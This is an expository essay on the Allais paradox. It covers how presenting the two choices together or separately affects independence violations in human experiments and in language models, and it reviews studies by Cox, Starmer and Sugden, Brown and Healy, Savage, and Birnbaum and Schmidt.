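# Joint and separate presentation of Allais choices to language models

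## What are the two Allais choices, and how can they be presented?

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles to which many people give answers that cannot both follow from expected utility, the textbook rule for choosing under known probabilities. Someone following this rule assigns a number, the utility, to every possible outcome, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each gamble, and takes the gamble with the larger sum. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the pair in 1952 as an argument against the rule. Economists at first thought it an ingenious curiosity. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, says it became central to decision theory in the late 1970s or early 1980s.

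People may answer differently when they see both choices together than when they see each one alone. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, may do so too. For a model, the two presentations can be very different, because both questions can appear in one message or each can appear in its own conversation, with no text from the other.

### The gambles

Allais's own sums were enormous. He offered 100 million francs for certain against a gamble on 500 million, and then a long shot at the one against a slightly longer shot at the other. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, put a more modest version to 72 respondents, in hypothetical Israeli pounds:

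- Problem 1: take 2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays 2,500 with probability 33 percent, 2,400 with probability 66 percent and nothing with probability 1 percent.
- Problem 2: take a 34 percent chance of 2,400, or a 33 percent chance of 2,500, with nothing otherwise.

The safe rate, the share of answers to one problem that pick the safer gamble, fell from 82 percent in Problem 1 to 17 percent in Problem 2.

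Each majority choice seems reasonable on its own. In Problem 1, the gamble offers a chance at an extra 100 pounds but carries a small risk of getting nothing, while the other option guarantees 2,400. In Problem 2, both options will probably pay nothing, and 33 and 34 percent feel much the same, so people choose the larger prize. The average payout doesn't explain the switch, because the riskier option is worth nine pounds more on average in both problems (2,409 against 2,400, then 825 against 816).

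Yet no utility function allows the two majority choices together. Set the utility of nothing at zero, which loses no generality because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Then the safer choice in Problem 1 and the riskier choice in Problem 2 imply:

Problem 1: u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400), and therefore 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500)

Problem 2: 0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400)

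The second line flatly contradicts the first. A cautious person can choose the safer gamble twice and a bold one the riskier gamble twice, and expected utility has room for both. It has no room for an Allais reversal, which is the safer gamble in the first problem and the riskier one in the second. It equally excludes the opposite reversal, riskier first and safer second, but people produce that one much less often. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, count this lopsidedness as part of the paradox. In one experiment that they re-analysed, with 186 students and sums in the millions, 55 percent gave the Allais reversal and 3 percent the opposite one. (Across 83 experiments they find the effect fragile, and some designs turn it round.)

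The two problems differ only in an outcome that both options share. In Problem 1, the certain 2,400 can be split into a 34 percent chance of 2,400 and a 66 percent chance of 2,400, so both options contain a 66 percent chance of 2,400. Replacing that shared chance with a 66 percent chance of nothing produces Problem 2. Economists call two problems related in this way a common-consequence pair.

Kahneman and Tversky also used a common-ratio pair, which multiplies every winning probability by the same factor. The first problem offers 3,000 for certain or 4,000 with probability 80 percent; the second offers 3,000 with probability 25 percent or 4,000 with probability 20 percent. Anyone who takes the certain 3,000 and then the 20 percent chance of 4,000 again has no utility function:

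First problem: u(3,000) > 0.80 u(4,000)

Second problem: 0.20 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000), and therefore 0.80 u(4,000) > u(3,000)

When answers are noisy, the size of the gap in expected utility between the options matters. The gap is the same in both problems of the common-consequence pair, but in the common-ratio pair the second gap is a quarter of the first. The second common-ratio problem is therefore a closer choice for everyone, including people who follow expected utility but sometimes make mistakes.

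### The independence axiom

The contradiction points to a particular assumption inside expected utility. The independence axiom states that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not change which of the two is preferred. In symbols, write p ≽ q for "p is at least as good as q". Then for all gambles p, q and r, and every α strictly between 0 and 1:

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r

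Here αp + (1 − α)r is the gamble that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. Expected utility theory combines independence with two less contentious conditions, that preferences rank all gambles without cycles and that they are continuous in a technical sense. A person's preferences satisfy all three conditions exactly when they rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function.

Mongin shows how Allais's original numbers bear on the axiom, and the same steps work for the version in Israeli pounds. Let p be 2,400 for certain, let q be a gamble that pays 2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing, and let α be 0.34. The two mixtures are the options of Problem 1 if r is 2,400 for certain, and the options of Problem 2 if r is nothing. Under the axiom, the preference in each problem depends only on whether p is better than q, so it must be the same in both. In the common-ratio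 pair, p is 3,000 for certain, q is an 80 percent chance of 4,000, r is nothing, and α is 0.25.

This derivation depends on two assumptions, which Mongin states explicitly. The first is that a gamble whose prize is another gamble is identical to the single gamble obtained by multiplying the probabilities. A person who rejects this assumption could reverse between the two choices and still accept independence. The second is that a choice shows a preference. This is a useful simplification for people, but it is more doubtful for a language model, whose answer to the same question can vary from one run to the next.

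The American statistician Leonard Savage defended the axiom as a standard of rational choice, but Allais thought that a prudent and perfectly rational person might break it.

### How a language model comes to an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and for the Claude models it averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software then draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

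"The text so far" is limited by the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can reference when it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's recent models have room for a million tokens. An Allais pair needs perhaps 150, so it fits easily, and the presentation depends on which text the experimenter puts in the window.

OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". A conversation continues only because the application sends the earlier messages with each new one, or has OpenAI store them and add them back. A fresh conversation is a request without that history. An experimenter who wants one has to make sure that no history is included, since a stored conversation or a retrieval system that fetches old notes can put the first problem back into the context window without the experimenter noticing.

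Presenting each problem in a fresh conversation hides the other problem from the model, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* distinguishes the text in front of a model from the knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training has fixed. The Allais paradox has been in textbooks for decades, so a model may well have learned both the puzzle and the approved solution. Showing both problems at once probably makes the puzzle easier to recognise, in which case consistent answers could come from recall as well as from comparing the gambles.

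Because the software draws tokens at random, the same model can pick the safer gamble in one run and the riskier gamble in the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model must reply with one letter and gives the safer gamble a probability of 75 percent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, so the safe rate rises to 90 percent. At temperature 2, it falls to about 63 percent. A safe rate therefore describes a model at a particular temperature. At temperature 0 the software should, in principle, always pick the most likely token, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. Some models no longer offer this setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests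 on to many companies' models, lists temperature in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes these extra tokens, which the user may never see, and a setting for how much effort the model should put into them. Reasoning changes the Allais task considerably, because the model can write out expected payouts or name the paradox before choosing, whereas without reasoning its choice may depend on a single sampled token.

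Whether this reasoning remains available in later turns depends on the model. In Anthropic's interface, Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep earlier reasoning in the context window by default, while older ones keep only the visible answers. OpenAI's documentation shows reasoning tokens being discarded between turns, but its newer guide to conversation state describes a setting that keeps them on models that support it. Two experiments with the same visible messages can therefore give a model different context for its second answer.

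### Separate, two-turn and same-prompt presentation

An experimenter can present the two problems to a model in three ways. Separate presentation puts each problem in a new conversation. Two-turn presentation gives the second problem in the same conversation, after the model has answered the first. Same-prompt presentation puts both problems in one message. "Joint presentation" refers to either of the last two when the difference between them doesn't matter.

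| Presentation | In context for the first answer | In context for the second answer | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Different people, one problem each |
| Two-turn | Problem 1 | Problem 1, the answer to it, Problem 2 | Successive screens in one session |
| Same-prompt | Both problems | Both problems and the first answer | Both problems on one page |

The table translates directly into probabilities. Let x₁ and x₂ be the texts of the problems, a₁ and a₂ the answers, and let P(a | x) be the probability of answer a when x is in the context window. Leaving written reasoning aside, the probability of a given pair of answers is:

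Separate: P(a₁ | x₁) × P(a₂ | x₂)

Two-turn: P(a₁ | x₁) × P(a₂ | x₁, a₁, x₂)

Same-prompt: P(a₁ | x₁, x₂) × P(a₂ | x₁, x₂, a₁)

In two-turn presentation, the first answer cannot depend on the second problem, as long as the opening message is the same as in separate presentation and doesn't hint that another problem is coming. Any effect of two-turn presentation must therefore appear in the second answer. Same-prompt presentation can change both answers. The model still writes one answer before the other, so the first becomes part of the context for the second. A model that has just written "the safer one" may repeat it out of textual habit, and if the safer options carry the same label, the repetition will look like respect for the independence axiom.

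These formats are close but imperfect matches for the ones used with people. In the second turn, a model still has the exact text of the first problem in its context, while a person on a second screen only partly remembers it. A person given both problems on one sheet can also go back and change an answer, which a model answering without written reasoning can't do.

Human and model experiments differ most when the problems are presented separately. In a single-task design, each person answers only one of the problems, so the researcher compares two groups and cannot observe a reversal by any individual. With a model, the same weights can answer both problems thousands of times each, with no answer affecting the next. No human experiment can do this, because people cannot forget on request. The researcher can then measure how often the same model chooses the safe option on each problem, but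 the answers don't form natural pairs, because a given reply to Problem 1 is no more related to one reply to Problem 2 than to any other.

Joint presentation may be realistic for a person who makes both choices in one afternoon, but a widely used model answers millions of unconnected conversations. One user asks whether to accept a certain sum or hold out for slightly more at a slight risk. Another asks which of two long shots to take. If the model recommends safety to the first and the larger prize to the second, neither user sees a problem, and the model could not detect the conflict from either context window. Yet there may be no single utility function that fits its advice across all users.

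A developer who tests the model only with both problems in one prompt learns about P(a₂ | x₁, x₂, a₁), but the second user, who presents only the second problem, gets an answer drawn from P(a₂ | x₂). These two probabilities need not be equal in a language model, so a model could choose consistently within each conversation while its answers across conversations fit no utility function.

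## Do people violate independence less when they see both choices?

Seeing both problems at once could make people reverse less often, because they can notice how much the problems share and may then want to answer them the same way. People who see the problems a week apart probably won't make the connection. Seeing them together may not reduce reversals, though, if people read both problems without comparing them, or if they compare them carefully and, like Allais, see nothing wrong with answering them differently.

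A clean test would show people the same Allais pair either on one page or separately, with the wording, order and payment held fixed. None of the experiments in this section does exactly this. The closest one varies whether people know the later problems in advance, and another uses a long list of choices instead of an Allais pair.

### Random payment and the isolation hypothesis

Much of the evidence comes from a dispute about how to pay people in experiments. Economists like to pay people according to their choices, but if every answer is paid, someone who has already secured a win may take more risk on the next problem. The usual solution is to let people answer all the problems, draw one at random, and pay only for that one. This works if people consider each problem on its own, an assumption economists call the isolation hypothesis. If the hypothesis always held, seeing two problems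 together would not change anyone's answers.

An Allais experiment that pays for one randomly chosen answer can depend on the independence axiom, the rule it is supposed to test. Suppose a person answers two problems and a coin toss decides which answer counts. If she has already chosen gamble C in one, her choice between A and B in the other is a choice between ½A + ½C and ½B + ½C, the kind of mixture that the axiom describes. If she multiplies out the probabilities and obeys the axiom, she has every reason to choose whichever of A and B she prefers, but if she breaks the axiom, she may not.

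*Paradoxes and mechanisms for choice under risk* (Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt, 2014) gives an example of how paying for one answer at random can change a person's choices without changing her preferences. Option A pays $30 for certain, and option B pays $100 or nothing with even odds. The hypothetical person follows rank-dependent utility, a theory in which people weight probabilities instead of taking them at face value. She values a sum of money at its square root, and she raises the probability of winning at least that much to the power 0.9. For her, A is worth √30, or 5.48, and B is worth 10 × 0.5^0.9, or 5.36, so she prefers A. If an experimenter asks her the same question twice and pays for one answer at random, choosing A both times is still worth 5.48. Choosing A once and B once gives her a quarter chance of $100, a half chance of $30 and a quarter chance of nothing, which is worth 5.53,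 so she gives two different answers to the same question.

A single-task design avoids this difficulty under every theory, because a person who answers one question and receives what she chose has nothing to combine it with. Harrison and Swarthout (2012), in *The Independence Axiom and the Bipolar Behaviorist*, used it to test isolation. Some of their subjects made one choice and received its outcome, while others made thirty, of which one counted. The single choices already showed probability weighting, so people can break independence without a second problem anywhere in sight. The preferences estimated from the thirty-choice answers were significantly different, which counts against isolation. (Their "bipolar behaviorist" is an economist who doubts the axiom when interpreting choices but trusts it when paying for them.)

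Brown and Healy, in *Separated Decisions*, object that this kind of comparison changes two things at once. People who answer many problems face a different payment rule, and they have also seen many other gambles, which could change what they want. Earlier, in *On the Validity of the Random Lottery Incentive System*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) ran three experiments and found no significant difference between answers under random payment and those of people who faced a single real choice.

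### Five problems under eight payment schemes

Cox and colleagues came closest to the question of this section. In a laboratory at Georgia State University, 506 people chose between gambles that the experimenters settled by drawing one of 20 numbered balls. There were five problems, three of which matter for independence:

- The sure-$6 problem: $6 for certain, or an 80 percent chance of $10.
- The long-shot problem: a 25 percent chance of $6, or a 20 percent chance of $10.
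- The topped-up problem: $6 with probability 25 percent and $12 with probability 75 percent, or $10 with probability 20 percent, $12 with probability 75 percent and nothing with probability 5 percent.

The sure-$6 and long-shot problems form a common-ratio pair, in which every winning probability falls to a quarter of its value. The topped-up and long-shot problems form a common-consequence pair, in which a 75 percent chance of $12 in both options becomes a 75 percent chance of nothing. Unusually for a common-consequence pair, neither problem contains a certain option.

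In the single-task part, 231 people answered one problem each. Of the 58 offered a sure $6, 9 (16 percent) took it, and of the 58 given the long-shot problem, 16 (28 percent) chose the safer gamble. Allais would have predicted a fall in the safe rate, but it rose, though the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). On the topped-up problem, 11 of 38 people (29 percent) chose the safer gamble, almost the same share as on the long shot. So neither Allais effect appeared among people who saw only one problem, although both should have if separate presentation brings out the paradox.

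Some of these people might have answered the two problems inconsistently if given both, since equal numbers could have reversed in each direction. The other 275 subjects answered all five problems, one per screen and in random order, under seven payment schemes. The table counts their reversals, treating the long-shot problem as the second of each pair regardless of the order in which a subject saw them.

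| Payment | Subjects | Saw all problems first? | Common-ratio pair: Allais / opposite reversals | Common-consequence pair: Allais / opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at random | 40 | No | 10 / 11 | 9 / 15 |
| One answer at random | 40 | Yes | 9 / 6 | 5 / 13 |
| One answer at random, but every gamble played out straight after the choice | 40 | Yes | 13 / 4 | 3 / 7 |
| Every answer, straight after the choice | 39 | Yes | 5 / 9 | 1 / 10 |
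| Every answer, separate draws at the end | 38 | Yes | 9 / 3 | 7 / 8 |
| Every answer, one shared draw at the end | 38 | Yes | 14 / 3 | 6 / 7 |
| A fifth of every answer, one shared draw at the end | 40 | Yes | 10 / 10 | 2 / 7 |

The first two groups had the same payment rule and differed only in what they knew beforehand. People in the no-preview group saw each problem only when they had to answer it. People in the preview group first received an envelope containing five problems on separate slips of paper, which they could spread out on the desk. On the common-ratio pair, 21 of 40 people without a preview (53 percent) chose the safer option in one problem and the riskier option in the other, compared with 15 of 40 with a preview (38 percent).

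That gap is the best evidence for the claim, but it is weak. Cox and colleagues do not test the gap for statistical significance. An ordinary test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.18, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 37 percentage points fewer mixed choices with a preview to 7 points more. On the common-consequence pair, fewer people again made mixed choices with a preview (18 against 24), but the same 80 people produced both gaps, so the two gaps are not independent evidence.

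The preview also had little effect on the Allais pattern in the common-ratio pair. Allais reversals fell from 10 to 9, and nearly all of the drop in reversals came from opposite reversals, which fell from 11 to 6. If each person's two answers had been unrelated, the safe rates in these groups would have produced about 50 percent mixed choices on that pair, so some of the mixing may be random error.

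Seeing all the choices first did not remove systematic violations either. The preview group chose the safe option 43 percent of the time in the long-shot problem and 23 percent in the topped-up problem, a common-consequence effect that is significant only at the 10 percent level (p = 0.058). The effect ran in the opposite direction to Allais's, with people taking more risk when the shared outcome was good. The no-preview group showed no significant effect on either pair. The preview group therefore does better on the count of mixed choices but worse on tests of whether reversals lean in one direction.

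Results from the other five groups give the claim some support. Everyone in them had a preview, and their rates of mixed choice were all lower than in the no-preview group, at 32 to 50 percent on the common-ratio pair and 23 to 39 percent on the common-consequence pair. But their payment rules also differed. And three of the five showed a common-ratio effect in Allais's direction, unlike the single-task subjects and the no-preview group.

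The no-preview group is also the closest human match for two-turn presentation. Because the order was random, some of these people got the two common-consequence problems back to back. Cox and colleagues found a common-consequence effect in those cases (p = 0.022), though not in the group as a whole. With only 30 observations, this may well be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that seeing the problems in quick succession makes people consistent.

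Telling people that more problems would follow made them more cautious on the first one. On that problem, the no-preview group was 27 percentage points more likely than single-task subjects to choose the safer gamble (p = 0.002). Both groups had seen only one problem, but the no-preview group knew that more choices would follow and that one, drawn at random, would determine their payment. People who were paid the same way but had seen all the problems in advance did not differ significantly from single-task subjects in the first round (p = 0.389). Another group also saw the problems in advance but was paid a fifth of the payoff from every answer, and it was more cautious than single-task subjects (p = 0.041). Cox and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about what was coming made the no-preview group cautious. An experimenter who says "here is the first of two problems" may therefore change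 the first answer before showing the second problem.

A further 77 people received all five slips, made four hypothetical choices and then made one that counted for certain. They chose the safe option 31 percent of the time on the sure-$6 problem, 42 percent on the long shot and 32 percent on the topped-up problem. These differences were not significant, so neither Allais effect appeared. Facing several problems did make people more cautious here: they chose the safe option 35 percent of the time across the three problems, compared with 23 percent for people given a single task.

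### One page, a price list and separate screens

In all these groups, people saw one problem on the screen when they answered. An experiment that Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published in 1991 showed both problems together. As Brown and Healy describe it, 160 people worked through a booklet of 22 problems, and the last two, an Allais pair, were on the same page, one directly above the other. The prizes were real, and the top prize was worth about $26 in 2010 dollars. Blavatskyy and colleagues report that 35.6 percent gave the Allais reversal and 8.8 percent the opposite one. So more than two in five people gave answers that no utility function allows, with both problems in front of them.

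This rules out the strongest version of the claim, that the conflict disappears once people can see both choices. It cannot show whether putting both problems on one page reduced violations a little, because all four of Starmer and Sugden's groups saw them that way. The groups differed in the order of the two problems and in whether a die roll decided which answer counted for payment. Random payment had a statistically significant effect on people's answers in one comparison (p = 0.043) but not in the other (p = 0.356).

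Brown and Healy ran two experiments with different displays. Subjects made twenty choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one. The safer gamble was the same each time, paying $10 or $5 with even odds. The riskier one paid $15 or nothing, and the chance of getting $15 rose from 5 percent in row 1 to 100 percent in row 20.

This is a price list, a standard tool for measuring attitudes to risk, and it doesn't test the independence axiom the way an Allais pair does. Someone who prefers more money to less may start with either gamble, but should switch at most once, to the riskier one, as its odds improve.

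In the first experiment, all twenty rows appeared in order on one screen. Of the 60 people who knew that only row 14 would count, 70 percent chose the riskier gamble in that row, compared with 52 percent of the 60 who knew that a random row would count (p = 0.041). Both groups saw the same list, so the possibility that another row might count seems to have changed how people answered row 14. Brown and Healy therefore suspected the list format, and in a second experiment they showed each row on its own screen, in random order. This time, 56 percent of those paid for row 14 chose the riskier gamble, as did 59 percent of those paid for a random row (p = 0.697).

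Brown and Healy conjecture that a list encourages people to treat all its rows as one large decision, which would bring back the problem in the coin-toss example. They conclude that separate screens give honest answers and that a list may not, and they find earlier tests consistent with this. For example, the third experiment by Cubitt and colleagues showed twenty problems on separate screens and found no significant effect of random payment. The evidence for a difference between the list and the separate screens is weaker than it appears, because a significant result in one experiment and an insignificant result in the other do not establish that the two differ. On the published percentages, the payment effects differ by about 22 points, with a p-value of about 0.08. The conclusion also depends on Brown and Healy's stated assumption that the payment rule does not change people's underlying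 preferences.

People answered much more consistently in the list. Under random payment, 5 percent of people switched back from the riskier to the safer gamble at least once as the odds improved, compared with 33 percent of those who saw separate screens (p = 0.00013). Four of the 61 people with separate screens turned down a certain $15 for a gamble that could pay no more than $10. Nobody did so in the list, although a difference this small could be due to chance. Most of those who switched back did so within a few rows, and Brown and Healy suspect that they hesitated where the two gambles seemed about equally good.

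Of these results, this one fits the claim best, but it has two limitations. First, turning down better odds of the same prize breaks a simpler rule than independence, one that even Allais accepted. Second, the list differed from the separate screens in the order of the choices as well as in showing them together. A person moving down an ordered list sees the odds improve by one ball at a time, and can stay consistent simply by staying with the riskier gamble after first switching to it. An Allais pair has no such sequence. Even with both problems on one page, a person has to split a certain prize into two chances or rescale the probabilities to see how the problems relate.

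In the price list experiment, the share of people choosing the riskier gamble in each row was almost the same whether the rows appeared in a list or on separate screens (p = 0.996), but several times as many people switched back under one display as under the other. A researcher who compared only the shares would have concluded that the display made no difference.

### Design features that change the paradox

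Reversals were frequent on Starmer and Sugden's shared page, while the single-task groups showed no Allais effect. We can't conclude from this that seeing both problems makes people less consistent, because the two experiments used different gambles, and the choice of gambles alone can create or remove the paradox.

The re-analysis by Blavatskyy and colleagues covers 83 experiments on common-consequence pairs whose first problem offers a sure payoff. Each of its 9,152 observations is one person's answers to both problems, so the data include no experiments that gave each person only one problem. Blavatskyy and colleagues relate these answers to six features: the size of the prizes, whether they were real, how the experimenter described each gamble, whether the subjects were students, how close the middle prize was to the top prize, and how the riskier gamble divided its probability between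 the top prize and nothing.

Allais reversals were 13.5 percentage points more common, other things equal, when each gamble appeared as a plain list of probabilities than when it appeared in stages or as frequencies. The reversal rate also rose by about two points for each tenth of the top prize by which the middle prize moved closer to it. Doubling a real top prize added about three points. Hypothetical prizes raised the rate by about ten points, but this estimate is no longer significant after allowing for similarities among experiments by the same research team. Students reversed about as often as other people.

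The last feature mainly affects opposite reversals. In Allais's original first problem, the riskier gamble has a 10 percent chance of the top prize and a 1 percent chance of nothing. When experimenters make these two chances nearly equal, opposite reversals can outnumber Allais reversals. In one such experiment, with a 20 percent chance of the top prize and a 25 percent chance of nothing, 56 percent of people made the opposite reversal and 3 percent made the Allais reversal.

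The size of the prizes can matter just as much. In a laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, one of the 83, 36 percent of 70 students gave one reversal or the other when the hypothetical top prize was worth over $5 million. When it was worth about $28, 5 percent of 79 students did. The difference is twice the one that a preview made in Cox and colleagues' common-ratio pair.

None of the six features records whether people saw the two problems together or separately. Blavatskyy and colleagues use "presentation" to mean the wording of a single gamble, and an experimenter can describe a gamble in stages with either display. Their regression therefore cannot show whether seeing both problems reduces violations. It does show that a fair comparison has to use the same gambles, with the same wording and stakes.

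### How far the claim holds

The general claim that people violate independence more when they see the choices separately is unproven. The most direct evidence from single-task groups does not support it. Cox and colleagues found no Allais effect in those groups, but did find some among people who had seen every problem.

More plausibly, people who can study all the problems before answering any may contradict themselves somewhat less often, in either direction. The 15-point gap is consistent with that, but with 40 people in each group it is also consistent with no effect. No comparable evidence suggests a reduction when problems are simply shown on successive screens. For two problems on one page, the safest conclusion is that many people still reverse. An ordered list seems to make answers more orderly, but perhaps by giving people a sequence to follow, and it may also change what they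 choose.

In all these forms of joint presentation, participants must notice for themselves any conflict between their two answers. Pointing out the conflict, or splitting the outcomes so that the shared part is visible, gives them considerably more help than showing the two problems side by side.

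## Does seeing both choices correct a mistake?

Suppose a woman chooses the certain sum in the first Allais problem and the larger prize in the second, then sees the problems side by side and changes one answer. She may have noticed a mistake and fixed it, in which case her revised answers describe her preferences better than the original ones. Or she may still prefer both original answers but have changed one to avoid looking foolish for contradicting herself. Her revised answers are the same in either case, so counting reversals cannot show which explanation is correct.

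### Savage's table

Savage gave the inconsistent answers himself when Allais tried such problems on him around a conference in Paris in May 1952. In his book *The Foundations of Statistics*, he described how he changed his mind by imagining the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which would win. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, reproduce his table, with prizes in thousands of dollars:

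| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, safer | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Problem 1, riskier | 0 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Problem 2, safer | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Problem 2, riskier | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

Whichever gamble Savage takes, tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 in Problem 1 and nothing in Problem 2. His choice matters only if one of the first eleven tickets is drawn, and for those tickets both problems offer the same choice between $500,000 on all eleven and $2.5 million on ten with nothing on the other. Savage called the rule behind this reasoning the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some event, that event should play no part in the choice between them. He kept the safer gamble in Problem 1, switched to the safer gamble in Problem 2, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

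Pawitan and Lee ask why he changed the second answer and not the first, since the principle requires only that the two agree. Under expected utility, it depends on how much more he valued the larger prize. With the utility of nothing set at zero, the safer gamble is better on the eleven tickets when:

11 u(500,000) > 10 u(2,500,000), and therefore u(2,500,000) < 1.1 u(500,000)

Savage's final answers therefore imply that he valued the extra $2 million less than a tenth as much as the first $500,000. Someone who valued it more than that should have kept the riskier gamble in Problem 2 and changed the answer to Problem 1 instead. The table shows that the original answers conflict, but not which one was the mistake.

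The economist Ole Hagen raised a different objection in 1972, which Mongin endorses. An Allais pair specifies only probabilities, and Savage chose which tickets would carry the prizes. If the riskier gamble in Problem 2 paid on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11, it would still offer a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, but the two options in Problem 2 would have the same result only on tickets 12 to 90. Covering those tickets in both problems would no longer leave identical choices.

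So Savage's argument also requires the premise that only the probabilities of the prizes matter, not which tickets carry them. But people who accept this premise must regard both versions of the riskier gamble as equally good, so they cannot defend a reversal by moving the tickets around. They can defend it only by rejecting the sure-thing principle.

### Allais's reply

Allais did reject it, and Mongin finds two reasons in his writings. The first concerns certainty. A very prudent person may take a large guaranteed sum over a gamble that could leave her with nothing. When both options are risky, the same person may reasonably choose the higher average payout.

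The second reason is that the chances within a gamble have to be considered together. Eleven chances in 100 of winning a fortune mean something different when the other 89 also bring a fortune than when they bring nothing. In Allais's view, covering the last column of the table removes something a sensible person may care about.

This second reason compares gambles across the two problems. Mongin doubts that people use it when they first choose, but thinks they may find it later, when they try to explain their choices. Seeing both problems together could therefore give a person a reason to keep a reversal as well as a reason to abandon it.

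On Mongin's reading of Allais, rational people follow general rules that they are prepared to defend, and they stand by their choices when challenged. Researchers could test for this by giving people the arguments and seeing whether they change their answers.

### Experiments that let people revise

Kenneth MacCrimmon ran the first such experiment, published in 1968, with 38 business people. His Allais problems described investments whose returns depended on a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls, much like Savage's tickets. About 40 percent of subjects gave the paradoxical answers at first. They then read two answers, supposedly from other participants, one defending consistent choices and the other defending the Allais reversal, and said which they preferred and why. Finally, MacCrimmon interviewed them. By this stage their answers had moved towards the axiom, but Mongin points out that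 they may have taken the interviewer's explanations as attempts at persuasion.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky dropped the interview in their 1974 study. They gave 29 people Allais's original problems, had each person read an argument against his or her own answers, and then let them choose again. People who had been consistent read a case for Allais, and the others read a case for Savage. In the final round, 17 of the 29 gave the Allais reversal.

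Slovic and Tversky then asked 39 other people to rate the arguments before making any choice. These people tended to rate Allais's argument more highly, yet their choices clearly followed expected utility. This result is hard to interpret, and Slovic and Tversky drew no overall conclusion. One possible explanation is that the first group had earlier answers to defend. Wanting to appear consistent can preserve a reversal if people care more about sticking to their earlier answers than about making the two answers fit together.

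*Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, a much larger replication, used real payments and 147 subjects at the University of Osnabrück. The subjects made 30 choices in random order, including an Allais pair displayed as strips of numbered tickets. Tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble a subject took. The subjects then saw their two Allais answers together, read the opposing argument, and chose again.

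The number of people who violated the axiom was almost the same before the arguments (60) as after (61), but the direction of the violations changed. The first 60 were split fairly evenly between the two kinds of reversal, while afterwards 50 people gave the Allais reversal and 11 gave the opposite one.

Of the 60 people who read Savage's argument, 32 switched to consistent answers. Of the 87 who read Allais's, 31 switched to the Allais reversal and only 2 to the opposite one, a split that random switching would be unlikely to produce. According to the replication, Allais's argument was more persuasive because 31 people moved from consistency to the Allais reversal and only 16 moved the other way. But far more people read his argument, and the percentages don't show that either argument was clearly more persuasive. Of those who read Allais's argument, 36 percent adopted the Allais reversal.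 The published counts imply that at least 38 percent of those who began with that reversal gave it up after reading Savage's.

People may also have followed whichever argument the experimenter gave them. According to the replication, they would then have followed both arguments equally often, but 53 percent followed Savage's and 36 percent followed Allais's (p = 0.033). This difference makes pure obedience unlikely, but some obedience could still have contributed to both figures.

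Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked subjects which general rules they wanted their choices to obey, had them choose between gambles, and then showed them where their choices conflicted with those rules, without giving them an argument. According to the Osnabrück replication, 83 percent wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, and 75 percent of those violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34 percent of the violators changed their choices and 16 percent withdrew the rule, leaving about half who did neither.

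Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are mainly mistakes. Twice as many people changed their choices as gave up the rule, and the pressure came from their own statements rather than an experimenter's lecture. But someone who has just endorsed a rule may feel bound to obey it. Only a third of the violators corrected their choices, which is surprising if most violations were mistakes that people recognised once they saw them.

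### Seeing the shared part

Savage's table both puts the two problems next to each other and separates the tickets on which the options differ from those on which they agree. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum tested the separation alone in 2004, and he and Schmidt repeated the test with better controls for random error in *Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form* (2010).

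Each gamble paid according to one marble drawn from an urn of 100. One problem offered a choice between a safer gamble, in which 20 marbles paid $40 and 80 paid $2, and a riskier one, in which 10 paid $98 and 90 paid $2. The split version listed the safer gamble's 20 marbles as 10 and 10, and the riskier gamble's 90 as 10 and 80, so that each gamble had a separate line for the shared 80 marbles worth $2. The companion problem changed the prize for those 80 marbles to $98. A second Allais pair used the same three prizes but had 40 shared marbles, worth $40 in one problem and $98 in the other.

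Two groups of students, 104 and 107 people, answered every version twice, about 20 minutes apart. (The second group had slightly different prizes.) From how often people contradicted themselves on the same question, Birnbaum and Schmidt estimated how many would have reversed even without random error:

| Allais pair | Students | Usual display: Allais / opposite reversals | Split display: Allais / opposite reversals |
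|---|---|---|---|
| 80 shared marbles | 104 | 48% / 0% | 6% / 25% |
| 80 shared marbles | 107 | 65% / 3% | 11% / 17% |
| 40 shared marbles | 104 | 67% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 40 shared marbles | 107 | 74% / 0% | 7% / 0% |

Changing how each problem listed its outcomes had a very large effect, even when the problems were not shown side by side. If a researcher gave one group the usual problems on separate screens and another group Savage's table, the second group would probably show far fewer Allais reversals. The researcher could not attribute the difference to seeing both problems, because the table also lists the outcomes differently.

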